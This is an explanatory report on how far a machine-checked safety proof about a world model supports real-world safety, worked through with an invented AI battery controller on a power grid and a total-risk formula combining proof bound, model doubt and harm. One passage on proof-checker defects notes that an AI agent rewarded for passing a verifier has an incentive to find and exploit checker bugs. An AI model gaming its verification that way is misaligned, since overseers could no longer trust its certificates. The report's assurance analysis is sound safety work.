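# How much confidence a safety proof about a model gives in real-world safety

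## What a model-relative safety proof establishes

A safety proof for an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system keeps the probability of some harm below a stated limit. Researchers are now trying to produce such proofs for systems that act on physical surroundings, such as power grids. A theorem can only be proved about a mathematical description of the grid, and that description may be wrong. The *assessor*, meaning anyone who has to approve the system or review someone else's approval, must therefore judge how much confidence the proof gives in the system's safety on the actual grid.

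### The three parts of the proposal

Much of this work is called guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that David Dalrymple and other researchers set out in 2024. The proposal has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a certificate, which outsiders can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

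People write the world model in a safety proof, perhaps with the help of AI tools, so that others can inspect it. The term can mislead because it also commonly means an AI system's internal representation of the world, as it does in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026).

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, backs the approach with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the certificates are meant to verify that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification". The theorem therefore covers the controller and the model together, but not the physical surroundings. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, that AI progress outpaced the original plan, so £18 million moved from training AI models to building tools for modelling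 and verification. Ammann lists energy grid balancing among the uses, though researchers disagree about how far the approach can reach.

This report uses an invented example from that field throughout. A company wants an AI controller to decide when the large batteries on a regional power grid charge and discharge. Its engineers write a world model with equations for the flow of power through the lines, a description of how the batteries respond to commands, and probabilities for demand, weather and equipment faults. The specification limits the probability that the controller causes a wide-area blackout to at most one in a million per year. The verifier accepts a proof that the controller meets this limit in the model.

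The case is invented but plausible. Dalrymple's *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, in AI Frontiers, describes how grid operators must keep supply and demand in precise balance while thousands of renewable sources and batteries join the network. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a real project on AI agents that coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. The project's premise is that the lack of safety guarantees for such agents keeps the industry from adopting them.

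A proof can arrive at a figure like one in a million by giving every state of the modelled grid a score that is never negative and is at least 1 in any state of wide-area blackout. The checker then confirms that, from every state short of a blackout, the controller's action leaves the expected score after the next step no higher than the current score. The expected score at the first blackout or the end of the year, whichever comes first, is therefore no higher than the starting score. Since a blackout scores at least 1 and no score is negative, that expected score is at least the probability of a blackout during the year. So the starting score is an upper bound on that probability, and a starting score of 0.000001 gives a bound of one in a million. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and Ammann counts related scores, in the form of trained neural networks, among the certificates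 that the programme means to handle. An AI system can be used to find the score, because checking it takes far less work than finding it.

Every expectation in this argument uses the world model's probabilities. Suppose real equipment faults cluster during heatwaves, but the model treats them as independent. The real expected score may then rise where the modelled one falls, so even a correct proof would not establish the bound for the real grid.

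### A conditional result

The reasoning from certificate to real grid has this form:

1. In the world model, the controller causes a wide-area blackout with probability at most one in a million per year.
2. The world model is adequate for claims about wide-area blackouts.
3. Therefore, on the real grid, the controller causes a wide-area blackout with probability at most one in a million per year.

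The verifier establishes only premise 1. Premise 2 compares a mathematical object with a physical one, so a proof checker cannot accept or reject it, and a more rigorous proof of premise 1 does not make premise 2 more likely. By itself, the proof supports the conditional claim that if the world model is adequate, the probability of harm is at most q. A proof of this form is a *model-relative proof*, and q is its *proof bound*.

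People who favour formal methods know that a proof's guarantee depends on its assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as providing "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", and adds that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same point about scientific risk assessments in general. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is the probability given that the expert's argument is sound.

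Since q is an upper limit, the real probability of harm may be far below it even when the model is adequate. If the model is inadequate, the proof places no limit on the probability of harm, which may be large or small for reasons unrelated to the proof.

### Adequate is weaker than true

Premise 2 requires the world model to be adequate, which is a weaker condition than being exactly true. No model of a power grid could meet the stronger condition, because every one leaves out most of what happens in the wires. Ord and colleagues call a representation of a system adequate if it can predict the relevant features of the system at the required precision. Their example is Newtonian mechanics, which is strictly speaking false but adequate in many situations. It is clearly inadequate in others, such as calculating the orbitals of electrons in an atom.

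The Newtonian example shows that a model can be adequate for one use and not for another. Philosophers of science call this adequacy for purpose. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026), an essay on models in biology, takes this view and argues that the criteria for a model's success must vary with whether it is used to describe, explain or predict. This is a problem for safety claims, because a model's good record in one use may count for little in another. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with world models that AI systems learn for themselves, points out that a representation adequate for predicting rewards may omit information about contact or occupancy that a safety constraint needs. Similarly, a grid model that has forecast battery revenue well for years might contain nothing about how protective relays (the automatic switches that disconnect a line under stress)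 behave in a cascade of failures.

The required precision also depends on the claim. A world model that gets the yearly probability of a blackout right to within one in a thousand might be adequate for the claim that this probability is below 1%, but it is useless for the claim that the probability is below one in a million. An assessor can therefore judge a world model's adequacy only for a specific claim with a specific q. A developer who proves a smaller q on an unchanged model also makes premise 2 harder to satisfy.

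A proven bound on harm can hold for the real system even if the model is inaccurate, provided the model allows everything the real system might do. A model that deliberately allows more than that is called a sound over-approximation, and ARIA wants its modelling languages to support it. For instance, the grid engineers need not predict demand on a winter evening. They can prove the bound for any demand up to a ceiling. The model is then adequate with respect to demand as long as real demand stays under the ceiling, so the assessor has to check that the ceiling is high enough.

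### Chance, ignorance and confidence

The one-in-a-million figure and the worry about the model are different kinds of uncertainty. Risk analysts call chance in the world *aleatory* uncertainty. According to *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), this variability remains even under fully known conditions. More data may improve the estimate of the odds but will not remove the variability. *Epistemic* uncertainty is ignorance about something that is not itself random. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) illustrates both with a levee. The highest water level the levee will face is a matter of chance, whereas its capacity to withstand a given level is fixed but unknown to the decision-maker.

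Storms and equipment faults on the battery grid happen by chance. The world model assigns them probabilities, and the proof derives q from these. Whether the model is adequate for the blackout claim is already fixed rather than a matter of chance, but the assessor does not know the answer. The *model doubt*, d, is the assessor's probability that the model is inadequate.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the levee example suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of analysis. Transformer failures are random in a power-grid model that contains only average failure rates, but if the model tracks the condition of each transformer, some of that randomness becomes ignorance that an inspection could reduce. Modellers can also include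 their own ignorance in the world model. Ammann wants the programme's languages to accommodate both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to unknown quantities, and Knightian uncertainty, which does not. If the model is otherwise adequate, q already allows for any ignorance included this way. Model doubt concerns what the model omits or gets wrong without allowing for the error.

For some purposes the distinction doesn't matter. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) gives the example of a coin that may be unfair. Someone who cares only about the next toss faces both the chance in the toss and the doubt about the coin, and the two combine into uncertainty about a single event. An assessor considering one grid over the coming year is in much the same position, so it makes sense to ask for a single probability of harm.

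*Confidence* is the assessor's probability that a claim is true, and *doubt* is one minus that probability. Here the claim is itself about a probability. Suppose an assessor is 98% confident that the controller causes a blackout with probability at most one in a million per year. There is then a 2% chance that the stated limit fails to hold, not a 2% chance of a blackout. The 98% figure does not determine how probable a blackout would be if the limit failed to hold. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) makes the same distinction for components that learn from data. It separates the measure of a property, such as a sensor's accuracy, from the uncertainty in that measure, which expresses how much confidence one may have in the property.

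It may not be possible to put a trustworthy number on such confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied one of the most developed methods to frontier AI and predicted that it would give useful comparative judgements but might not give an absolute probability. A value of d is therefore a judgement that the assessor has to defend, not a measurement.

A model-relative proof still supports only the claim that a system is "probably safe", because the bound q is a probability and the assessor is not certain that the bound applies. According to a summary of the blackout article on AI Frontiers' author page, *David 'davidad' Dalrymple*, "probably safe" is not good enough for energy grids. That is still a fair reason to want proofs.

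### What else the guarantee rests on

The step from premise 1 to the real grid requires both an adequate world model and a specification that captures the harm people care about. Suppose that the engineers define a wide-area blackout as a loss of supply within their own region, and the controller sets off a cascade across the regional border. The theorem still holds, even though the neighbouring region has lost power. The word "causes" also involves a choice. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to a counterfactual in which the system does nothing, and someone must decide what doing nothing means for a fleet of batteries. *Assurance 2.0*, a method for building structured safety arguments, allows for this kind of doubt. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives "have we got the right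 top level claim?" as an example of uncertainty in the formulation of the argument itself.

The proof checker must be sound too. A theorem in the programme's planned database would be true, in Ammann's phrase, "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". The checker is probably the smallest worry in most cases, because designers can keep it small enough for people to examine closely, even when the AI system that searches for the proof is large and opaque.

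The system in the proof must also match the system on the grid. Ammann notes that an outside party needs good reason to trust that a proof applies to the system in question. If a company retrains its controller a week after verification, or installs new control software on the batteries, the proof may no longer apply to the system it is running.

If any of these fails, q no longer limits the real probability of harm, just as when the model is inadequate. From here on, model doubt includes these failures, except where a calculation separates them. Assessors will probably spend a growing share of their time on them. Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to understand and audit themselves.

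### The numbers in the running example

For the battery controller, the proof bound is q = 0.000001 per year. After reviewing the world model, the specification, the checker and the installed software, the assessor puts the model doubt at d = 0.02. The assessor also estimates the *harm if inadequate*, h, which is the probability of harm given that the model is inadequate. Here h = 0.05 per year, a one-in-twenty chance that the controller causes a wide-area blackout in a given year if the model is inadequate. All three values are invented, like the grid. Both q and h are probabilities of a blackout within a year, while d is the probability that something is wrong with the basis of the proof and has no time period.

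The developer would like the approval document to give the risk as one in a million per year, the figure the verifier certified. The assessor's doubt about the model is 20,000 times as large, but it is not the probability of a blackout, and q and h each apply only under a condition. A short formula combines the three numbers to give the yearly probability of a blackout caused by the controller, which is what the assessor should state.

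## Calculating real-world risk from a conditional proof

Every blackout that the battery controller might cause happens either when the world model describes the grid adequately or when it does not. An assessor can therefore work out the probability of each kind of blackout and add the two.

### The total-risk formula

Let X stand for the harm and A for the world model's being adequate. By the law of total probability,

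P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A. The model doubt d is P(not A), so P(A) is 1 − d, and h is P(X | not A). The proof does not supply P(X | A) itself, but it does show that P(X | A) is at most q. Putting q in its place gives the *total risk*, R:

R = (1 − d)q + dh

For the battery controller, the first term is 0.98 × 0.000001 = 0.00000098 and the second is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. Their sum is 0.00100098, or about one in a thousand per year, which is about a thousand times the figure the developer wanted in the approval document.

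R is an upper limit because q is an upper limit, but this makes little difference here. If the controller could never cause a blackout on an adequately modelled grid, the first term would be zero and the risk would still be 0.001. So even a proof that harm is impossible leaves a total risk of dh. Ord and colleagues observe that scientific reports quite often call a catastrophe impossible, and that its probability can still be above zero because the argument may be flawed.

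Of 100,000 controllers approved with these same three numbers, about 2,000 would have inadequate world models, and 5% of those, or 100, would cause a blackout in the first year. The other 98,000 would together cause at most 0.098 blackouts on average. So if a controller causes a blackout, there is about a 99.9% chance that its world model was inadequate.

Ord and colleagues give a similar case. A report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks the catastrophe unlikely, with a probability of one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the report's own figure adds only a thousandth of that. The reader should therefore put the probability of catastrophe at just over one in a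 million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. Both of the reader's inputs are guesses, and Ord and colleagues doubt that anyone could get accurate values for them, but they argue that even crude values change how one should interpret the report.

The correction is worth making only when the calculated probability is very low and the stakes are high. For example, the same small error term might raise a risk from 10% to 10.001%, a negligible change, or from 0.001% to 0.002%, which doubles it. The stakes matter because an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths justifies the analysis, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

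The engineers can include some of their doubts in the world model, for instance by assigning a probability to each of several rival descriptions of equipment faults, but the enlarged model might also be inadequate. Ord and colleagues note in a footnote that an argument can account for the possible failure of one of its parts, but that accounting for its own failure would require a further argument at a higher level.

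### Why doubt raises the risk here

Why should doubt about an argument raise the estimated risk? If the model is wrong, the real risk might seem as likely to be below the proof's bound as above it.

Rearranging the formula shows when it does:

R − q = d(h − q)

Doubt raises the figure if h is greater than q and lowers it if h is less. If the verifier had certified a blackout risk of 10% per year and h were still 5%, the total would be 9.9%, slightly below the certified figure. Ord and colleagues accept that the objection succeeds for arbitrary cases, but they reply that when the calculated probability is extremely low, practically any other value is higher. Doubt about the battery controller would lower the figure only if a controller with an inadequate model caused blackouts less than once in a million years.

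That is very hard to believe, because h is an average over all the ways the model might be inadequate. Many of them may well be harmless, but even if 99 in every 100 were, and the last carried a 1% chance of a blackout each year, h would be 0.0001, a hundred times q.

### The chain of confidence

The same formula appears in the safety assessment of nuclear power plants. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, call it "chain of confidence" reasoning and cite an annex of the IAEA's *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2018), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency. They write it as

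R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok)

P(ok) is the probability that the safety argument is correct, and corresponds to 1 − d. R(ok) is the risk if the argument is correct, and corresponds to q. R(not ok) is the risk if the argument is incorrect, and takes the place of h.

Assessors should be careful with Bloomfield and Rushby's description of R(not ok) as an estimate of the risk "absent this argument". The formula needs the probability of harm from a controller whose proof rests on an inadequate model, which could differ a good deal from the probability of harm from a controller that nobody has analysed. An inadequate model means the engineers have made a relevant mistake, whereas an unanalysed controller may be perfectly safe.

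Bloomfield (2024), in *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, states the formula for a system's *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when next called on to act. The formula's last term is an upper bound on that probability if the assessor's judgement is wrong, so the result is deliberately cautious. Bloomfield introduces the formula with two questions, "How wrong can I be?" and "How much does it matter?", and warns against "positional bargaining", presumably because a developer and a regulator could haggle over the confidence figure until the answer is acceptable.

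*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) considers the risk of flying in a newly certified type of aircraft. Suppose the safety case claims at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flights, and the assessor is 99% confident in that claim. If the true rate is no worse than one in a thousand when the claim is wrong, the overall risk is at most about one in 100,000 per flight, ten thousand times the claimed figure. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where a thorough assessment turned out to be badly wrong. Regulators already take precautions against such errors, such as monitoring new systems in operation, but the official risk figures don't account for the chance that the assessment is wrong.

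| Case | Bound if the argument is sound (q) | Doubt (d) | Harm if it is not (h) | d × h | Total risk (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-a-billion report | 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001001 |
| New aircraft type, per flight | 0.000000001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.000010001 |
| Battery controller, per year | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001001 |

In each row, the total is almost exactly d × h. The first two rows have the same q, but their totals differ by a factor of ten because the doubt, d, also differs by a factor of ten.

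### Theory, model and calculation

A single number for the doubt about an argument does not show where the doubt comes from. Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail: an inadequate background theory, an inadequate model derived from that theory, or a mistake in the calculation. Risk analysts more often distinguish uncertainty about a model from uncertainty about its parameters, which leaves out calculation mistakes and failures of the theory behind the model.

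An estimate of the probability that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth relies on a theory, a model and a calculation. The theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model consists of the positions, velocities and masses of the bodies, and decisions about what to ignore, such as the asteroid's inner structure or the pull of the other planets. The calculation derives the probability from the model.

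There are historical examples of all three kinds of failure. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody then knew of radioactive decay, which also heats the planet, so Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of theory, though a scientist who forgot radioactivity today would be making a modelling error. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used Imperial units where another expected metric ones.

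If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct, the probability that the whole argument is sound is

P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The middle term is conditional on T because a model built on a bad theory is less likely to be adequate. The last term is unconditional because someone can calculate correctly or incorrectly whether the model is good or bad.

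For the battery grid, the theory is the physics of electric power and the accepted methods for predicting equipment failure. The model is the engineers' description of this region's lines, batteries, relays and weather. The calculation derives the one-in-a-million figure from that description, and it is the part the proof checker examines.

Suppose the engineers had derived the same bound by hand, with a 1% chance of a mistake, and everything else stayed the same. Confidence in the whole argument would be 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.970. The doubt would be about 0.030, and with h at 0.05 the total risk would be about 0.0015 per year. A machine-checked proof removes nearly all of the extra 1% and brings the risk back to about 0.001, a reduction of about a third. A better proof checker could not repeat this gain, because the remaining 2% doubt comes almost entirely from the theory, the model and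 the match between the proof and the installed system, which the checker does not affect.

A proof checker also misses some mistakes that look like calculation errors. A proof about one program's arithmetic would not have prevented the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter, because the fault lay in how a second program interpreted the numbers. Only a proof that covered both programs and their units could have exposed it. Approximation raises a similar problem. Ord and colleagues point out that computers often replace continuous equations with discrete steps, which are sometimes a poor substitute. If the grid engineers prove their bound for a model that moves in one-second steps, the proof can be correct even though the real grid does something dangerous between steps. The assessor still has to count this in d, because the numerical error has become a modelling error.

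### Two particle colliders

Ord and colleagues test their argument on particle colliders, where the calculated risks are tiny but the feared harm is catastrophic. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started running in the United States, some people worried that it might create *strangelets*, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. A key part of the safety case was a physics paper whose argument was based on natural collisions between cosmic rays, which have apparently not destroyed the stars. It put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

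The paper reached its risk estimate in about 30 steps. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of a calculation or modelling error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. Ord and colleagues conclude that this would be much larger than the estimated risk, and that even the chance of error in a single step would be. A formal proof may have far more steps, but the checker examines each one, so length alone need not make the calculation doubtful. The checker does not examine the steps that turn physics into a mathematical model, so it gives no protection against errors there.

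The 0.3% is a value of d, and the two in a billion is a value of q. Since q should be compared with dh, the comparison also needs a value for h. With d at 0.3%, the doubt contributes more than two in a billion to the risk only if h is above roughly one in 1.5 million. Many readers would accept that h is that high for an argument about little-understood physics, but this is a separate judgement, and somebody convinced that strangelets cannot exist would reject it.

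The argument did have a flaw. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005 that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. By then RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original figure. So the error was harmless, as one would expect of most errors if h is well below 1. The new figure in turn depends on a complex model of how fast planets form.

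The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised a similar worry about black holes. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts how its safety arguments changed. In 1999 physicists gave assurances that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, answered in a 2003 report that any such black holes would rapidly evaporate, but the next year a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it. CERN then commissioned new work, which led in 2008 to a paper with several layers of argument. Johnson concludes that a very low computed probability of disaster is "virtually meaningless", since the chance of an error in deriving it is so much larger. This again compares d with q and leaves out h. The history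 is good evidence that d was not negligible, but much weaker evidence about the chance of disaster.

Because h is so hard to estimate for the LHC, Ord and colleagues ask how small it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, dh must be no more than 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 0.00000015. They generously assume that only one in 10,000 arguments as good as the LHC's has a serious error. Then h must be below 0.15%, and they think it overly bold to assume h is that low without a substantive argument.

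A defender of the collider could reply that a flaw in the safety paper would not make a disaster likely, because the LHC would still have to produce black holes, and they would have to survive and grow quickly. This may be a good reply. It is the kind of argument about h that Ord and colleagues were asking for, and it needs checking like any other.

An assessor of the battery controller can also start from a tolerable level of risk and solve the formula for h. Suppose the grid regulator would tolerate one blackout in 10,000 years. With d at 0.02, h would have to be about 0.005 or less, a tenth of the assessor's estimate. The developer then knows that the remaining task is to show that h is this low, rather than to prove a smaller q.

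### Does the reasoning forbid everything?

Ord and colleagues argue that even if a small doubt multiplied by an enormous loss is enough to block a particle collider, it isn't enough to stop someone from dropping a pencil. No one can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it could. *Not* dropping it therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the expected losses from the two choices cancel.

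The battery controller could plausibly cause a blackout by switching large amounts of power at the wrong moment, so the doubts do not cancel. The formula's result does not rule out approval by itself, because the assessor still has to compare it with the risk of refusing. Without the controller, human operators or older software would have to balance the grid, and they can cause blackouts too. If their risk were two in a thousand per year, a controller with a total risk of one in a thousand would be safer, even though that risk is a thousand times its proof bound.

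Ord and colleagues agree that some doubt will always remain, but they don't think this makes the situation hopeless. They say that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, and that what remains can be acceptable if dh is small enough for the stakes.

They also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take published risk figures at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million. Similarly, an assessor who gave the total-risk formula only a 10% chance of being the right method would put the battery controller's risk at about one in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the proof bound.

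### When the assessor can say nothing about h

Some assessors will be unwilling to put any figure on h. The only safe assumption is then h = 1, meaning that harm is certain if the model is inadequate. The formula becomes

R ≤ d + q − dq

For the battery controller, this gives a risk of 0.02000098, or about one in fifty, per year. That is twenty times the assessor's estimate of total risk, and almost all of it comes from doubt about the model.

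*Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) derived this bound for safety systems whose performance is measured by probability of failure on demand. That probability is fixed but unknown, so an expert's beliefs about it form a distribution over the values from 0 to 1. The expert's probability that the system will fail on the next demand is the mean of that distribution. Experts can rarely describe the whole distribution. They may be able to say only that they are, for example, 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is at most y.

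Let x be the remaining doubt, here 1%. Among the spreads of belief consistent with that statement, the average is highest when all the belief below y is moved up to y and all the belief above y is moved up to 1. The average is then (1 − x)y + x, which equals x + y − xy. Replacing x with d and y with q, and treating a year as a single demand, gives the bound for the battery controller.

The doubt and the claim enter this expression in the same way, so the total can never be smaller than the doubt, however strong the claim. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) applied the result to a kind of reasoning that came up when Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was being licensed in the early 1990s. The reactor's shutdown software had to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 0.0001,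 but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 0.001 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system. At one stage, people seemed to reason that since they were reasonably confident in 0.0001, they could claim only 0.001 and treat that figure as true.

For the bound x + y − xy to equal 0.001 when y is 0.0001, x must be about 0.0009, so the expert needs about 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. Even 99% confidence gives a bound of about 0.0101, which is ten times too large. Strengthening the claim further to 0.00001 does not help, because at 99% confidence the bound is still just over 0.01. The regulators accepted the Sizewell software on the revised figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

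Stricter targets soon become unreachable this way. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that a target of 0.00001 would require more than 99.999% confidence, and they doubt that experts would ever claim that much confidence or that anyone would believe them if they did. For the battery controller, with a proof bound of one in a million, the assessor would need 99.9991% confidence in the model to support the same target, but has only 98%.

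The bound is also easy to misuse over longer periods. The worst-case risk of 2% per year reflects doubt about a single fixed fact, whether the model is adequate, and that doubt does not recur each year. If an inadequate model makes a blackout certain in the first year, the chance of at least one blackout in ten years is still about 2%. Compounding the 2% as if each year carried a separate risk would wrongly give 18%. Bishop and colleagues similarly caution against calculating the chance of surviving many demands from the bound for one demand.

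Bishop and colleagues say that the bound given by h = 1 is too pessimistic to be useful when it rests on prior belief alone, before any record of failure-free operation. For a grid controller, h = 1 would mean that a faulty world model is certain to cause a regional blackout within a year, which few people would believe. But doubt can still account for most of the estimated risk under milder assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety system from a public case study. The group was about 90% confident that the probability of failure on demand was below 0.01, yet the average implied by their beliefs was 0.01 because unlikely but very bad values pulled it up.

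An assessor who can defend an upper limit on h below 1 can calculate a much lower risk. Bloomfield and colleagues mention that an assessor might be sure a claim is not wrong by more than a factor of 100. For the battery controller, that would cap h at 0.0001 and reduce the total risk from one in fifty per year at h = 1 to about three in a million. They warn that such a limit is harder to defend than the worst case. The safety proof provides no support for it.

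## Estimating the chance that the world model is inadequate

The total risk from the battery controller is almost exactly d × h, so if the assessor's d is five times too low, the stated risk is also about five times too low. The assessor therefore needs to justify the value of 0.02. They can check how often similar arguments have been flawed, compare the model's predictions with the real grid's behaviour, and ask people who know such grids well.

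### How often careful arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues start with the retraction rate of scientific papers, which they treat as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws because a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Ord and colleagues add that the hard sciences may be less prone to error than more applied ones.

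Calculation errors are more common. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, even though a mistake can kill. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude better, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. But about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, and audits of spreadsheets in everyday use have found error rates of around 88%.

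These figures range from 0.006% to 88% largely because they count different things. Most of the spreadsheet errors presumably changed nothing important, whereas a retraction usually requires a flaw that invalidates the paper. Model doubt is closer to a retraction rate. Machine checking also makes arithmetic errors in the proof unlikely, though the hospital figures are still somewhat relevant to the line ratings and battery settings that engineers typed into the world model by hand. The retraction rates give a rough lower bound for d. An assessor who puts d below 0.001 has to explain why this argument is more reliable than a typical paper in a well-scrutinised journal.

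### Where verified software fails

Software with machine-checked proofs is a closer comparison, because those proofs also depend on a formal description of the software's surroundings.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Their tool generated random C programs, ran each one through several compilers and compared the outputs. Each program had only one correct output, so a disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at least once.

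Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved that its main transformations preserve a program's meaning. They found six bugs in its front end, which the proof did not cover, and these bugs produced wrong code. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the target processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. They found no bugs in the proved middle part after six years of processor time, although all the other compilers they tested had bugs in that part.

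The processor description serves as a world model in CompCert's proof, and the missing limit is the sort of omission that d has to cover. A later review, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), similarly found that none of the known problems were in the verified parts and that most were in the final stage, which prints the assembly instructions. It mainly recommends checking the description of those instructions against the actual hardware. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), the makers of that control platform for nuclear plants use CompCert but reduce their risk by strictly avoiding the extensions that nobody has proved correct.

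In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. They searched for bugs for more than eight months, including in the proved protocols, by reading the code and simulating network and disk faults. They found 16 bugs, none in the protocols. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the protocols to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

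Many of the eleven bugs came from false assumptions about the systems' surroundings. One system's code relied on a single network read returning a whole request. Another's relied on the network never losing or duplicating a message, even though the system used a transmission method that allows both. One of the specification bugs was more debatable. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the code that discards duplicate requests in one system, and it still passed verification. Its developers replied that they already knew the specification did not cover duplicates. Even if they had intended that, a customer who relied on the proof for protection against duplicates would have been mistaken.

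Three research prototypes are a small sample, and both studies are now old. More recent audits mostly fit the same pattern. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an AI agent's attempt to break lean-zip, a compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the proved code. It did find one in the runtime that every program written in the language Lean depends on, and a way to crash an unverified part of lean-zip.

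A clean record for verified code can mean that nobody has looked hard enough for bugs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. The other four were in verified specifications and proof code, and included a wrong constant and a false proof about how the software encodes data. A few months before the paper's last revision, Bhargavan (2026) wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of one of these libraries, which Bhargavan's company maintains. Bhargavan also reported only two specification bugs in nine years of use of an older library.

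Bugs in the proof tools also add some doubt. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found defects in three proof checkers and five solvers that could lead them to accept false results. The 2022 review of CompCert considered it unlikely that someone would hit a checker bug by accident and not notice. That is reasonable for a human author, but Philipp points out that an AI agent rewarded for passing the verifier has an incentive to find such bugs. For most kinds of certificate, Philipp proposes building two separate checkers, each with its own correctness proof.

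Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three verified systems they studied, so the chance that something outside a proof is wrong is close to 1. But d covers only faults that make the proof inapplicable to one particular safety claim. None of these studies counts how many verified systems have such a fault, so they are better evidence about where to look for faults than about the size of d. An hour of checking the boundary between the proof and its surroundings will probably reduce d more than an hour of checking the proof.

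### Faults in specifications

Specifications have a worse record than proofs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written formal specifications. The audit found 80 of the specifications arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. AI-written specifications do no better. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial audit rejected between a third and a half of the specifications that AI systems wrote as a separate task, and nearly two thirds of those from systems that did the whole job. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) also found faults in the specifications of software that had already passed verification, some of them several years old.

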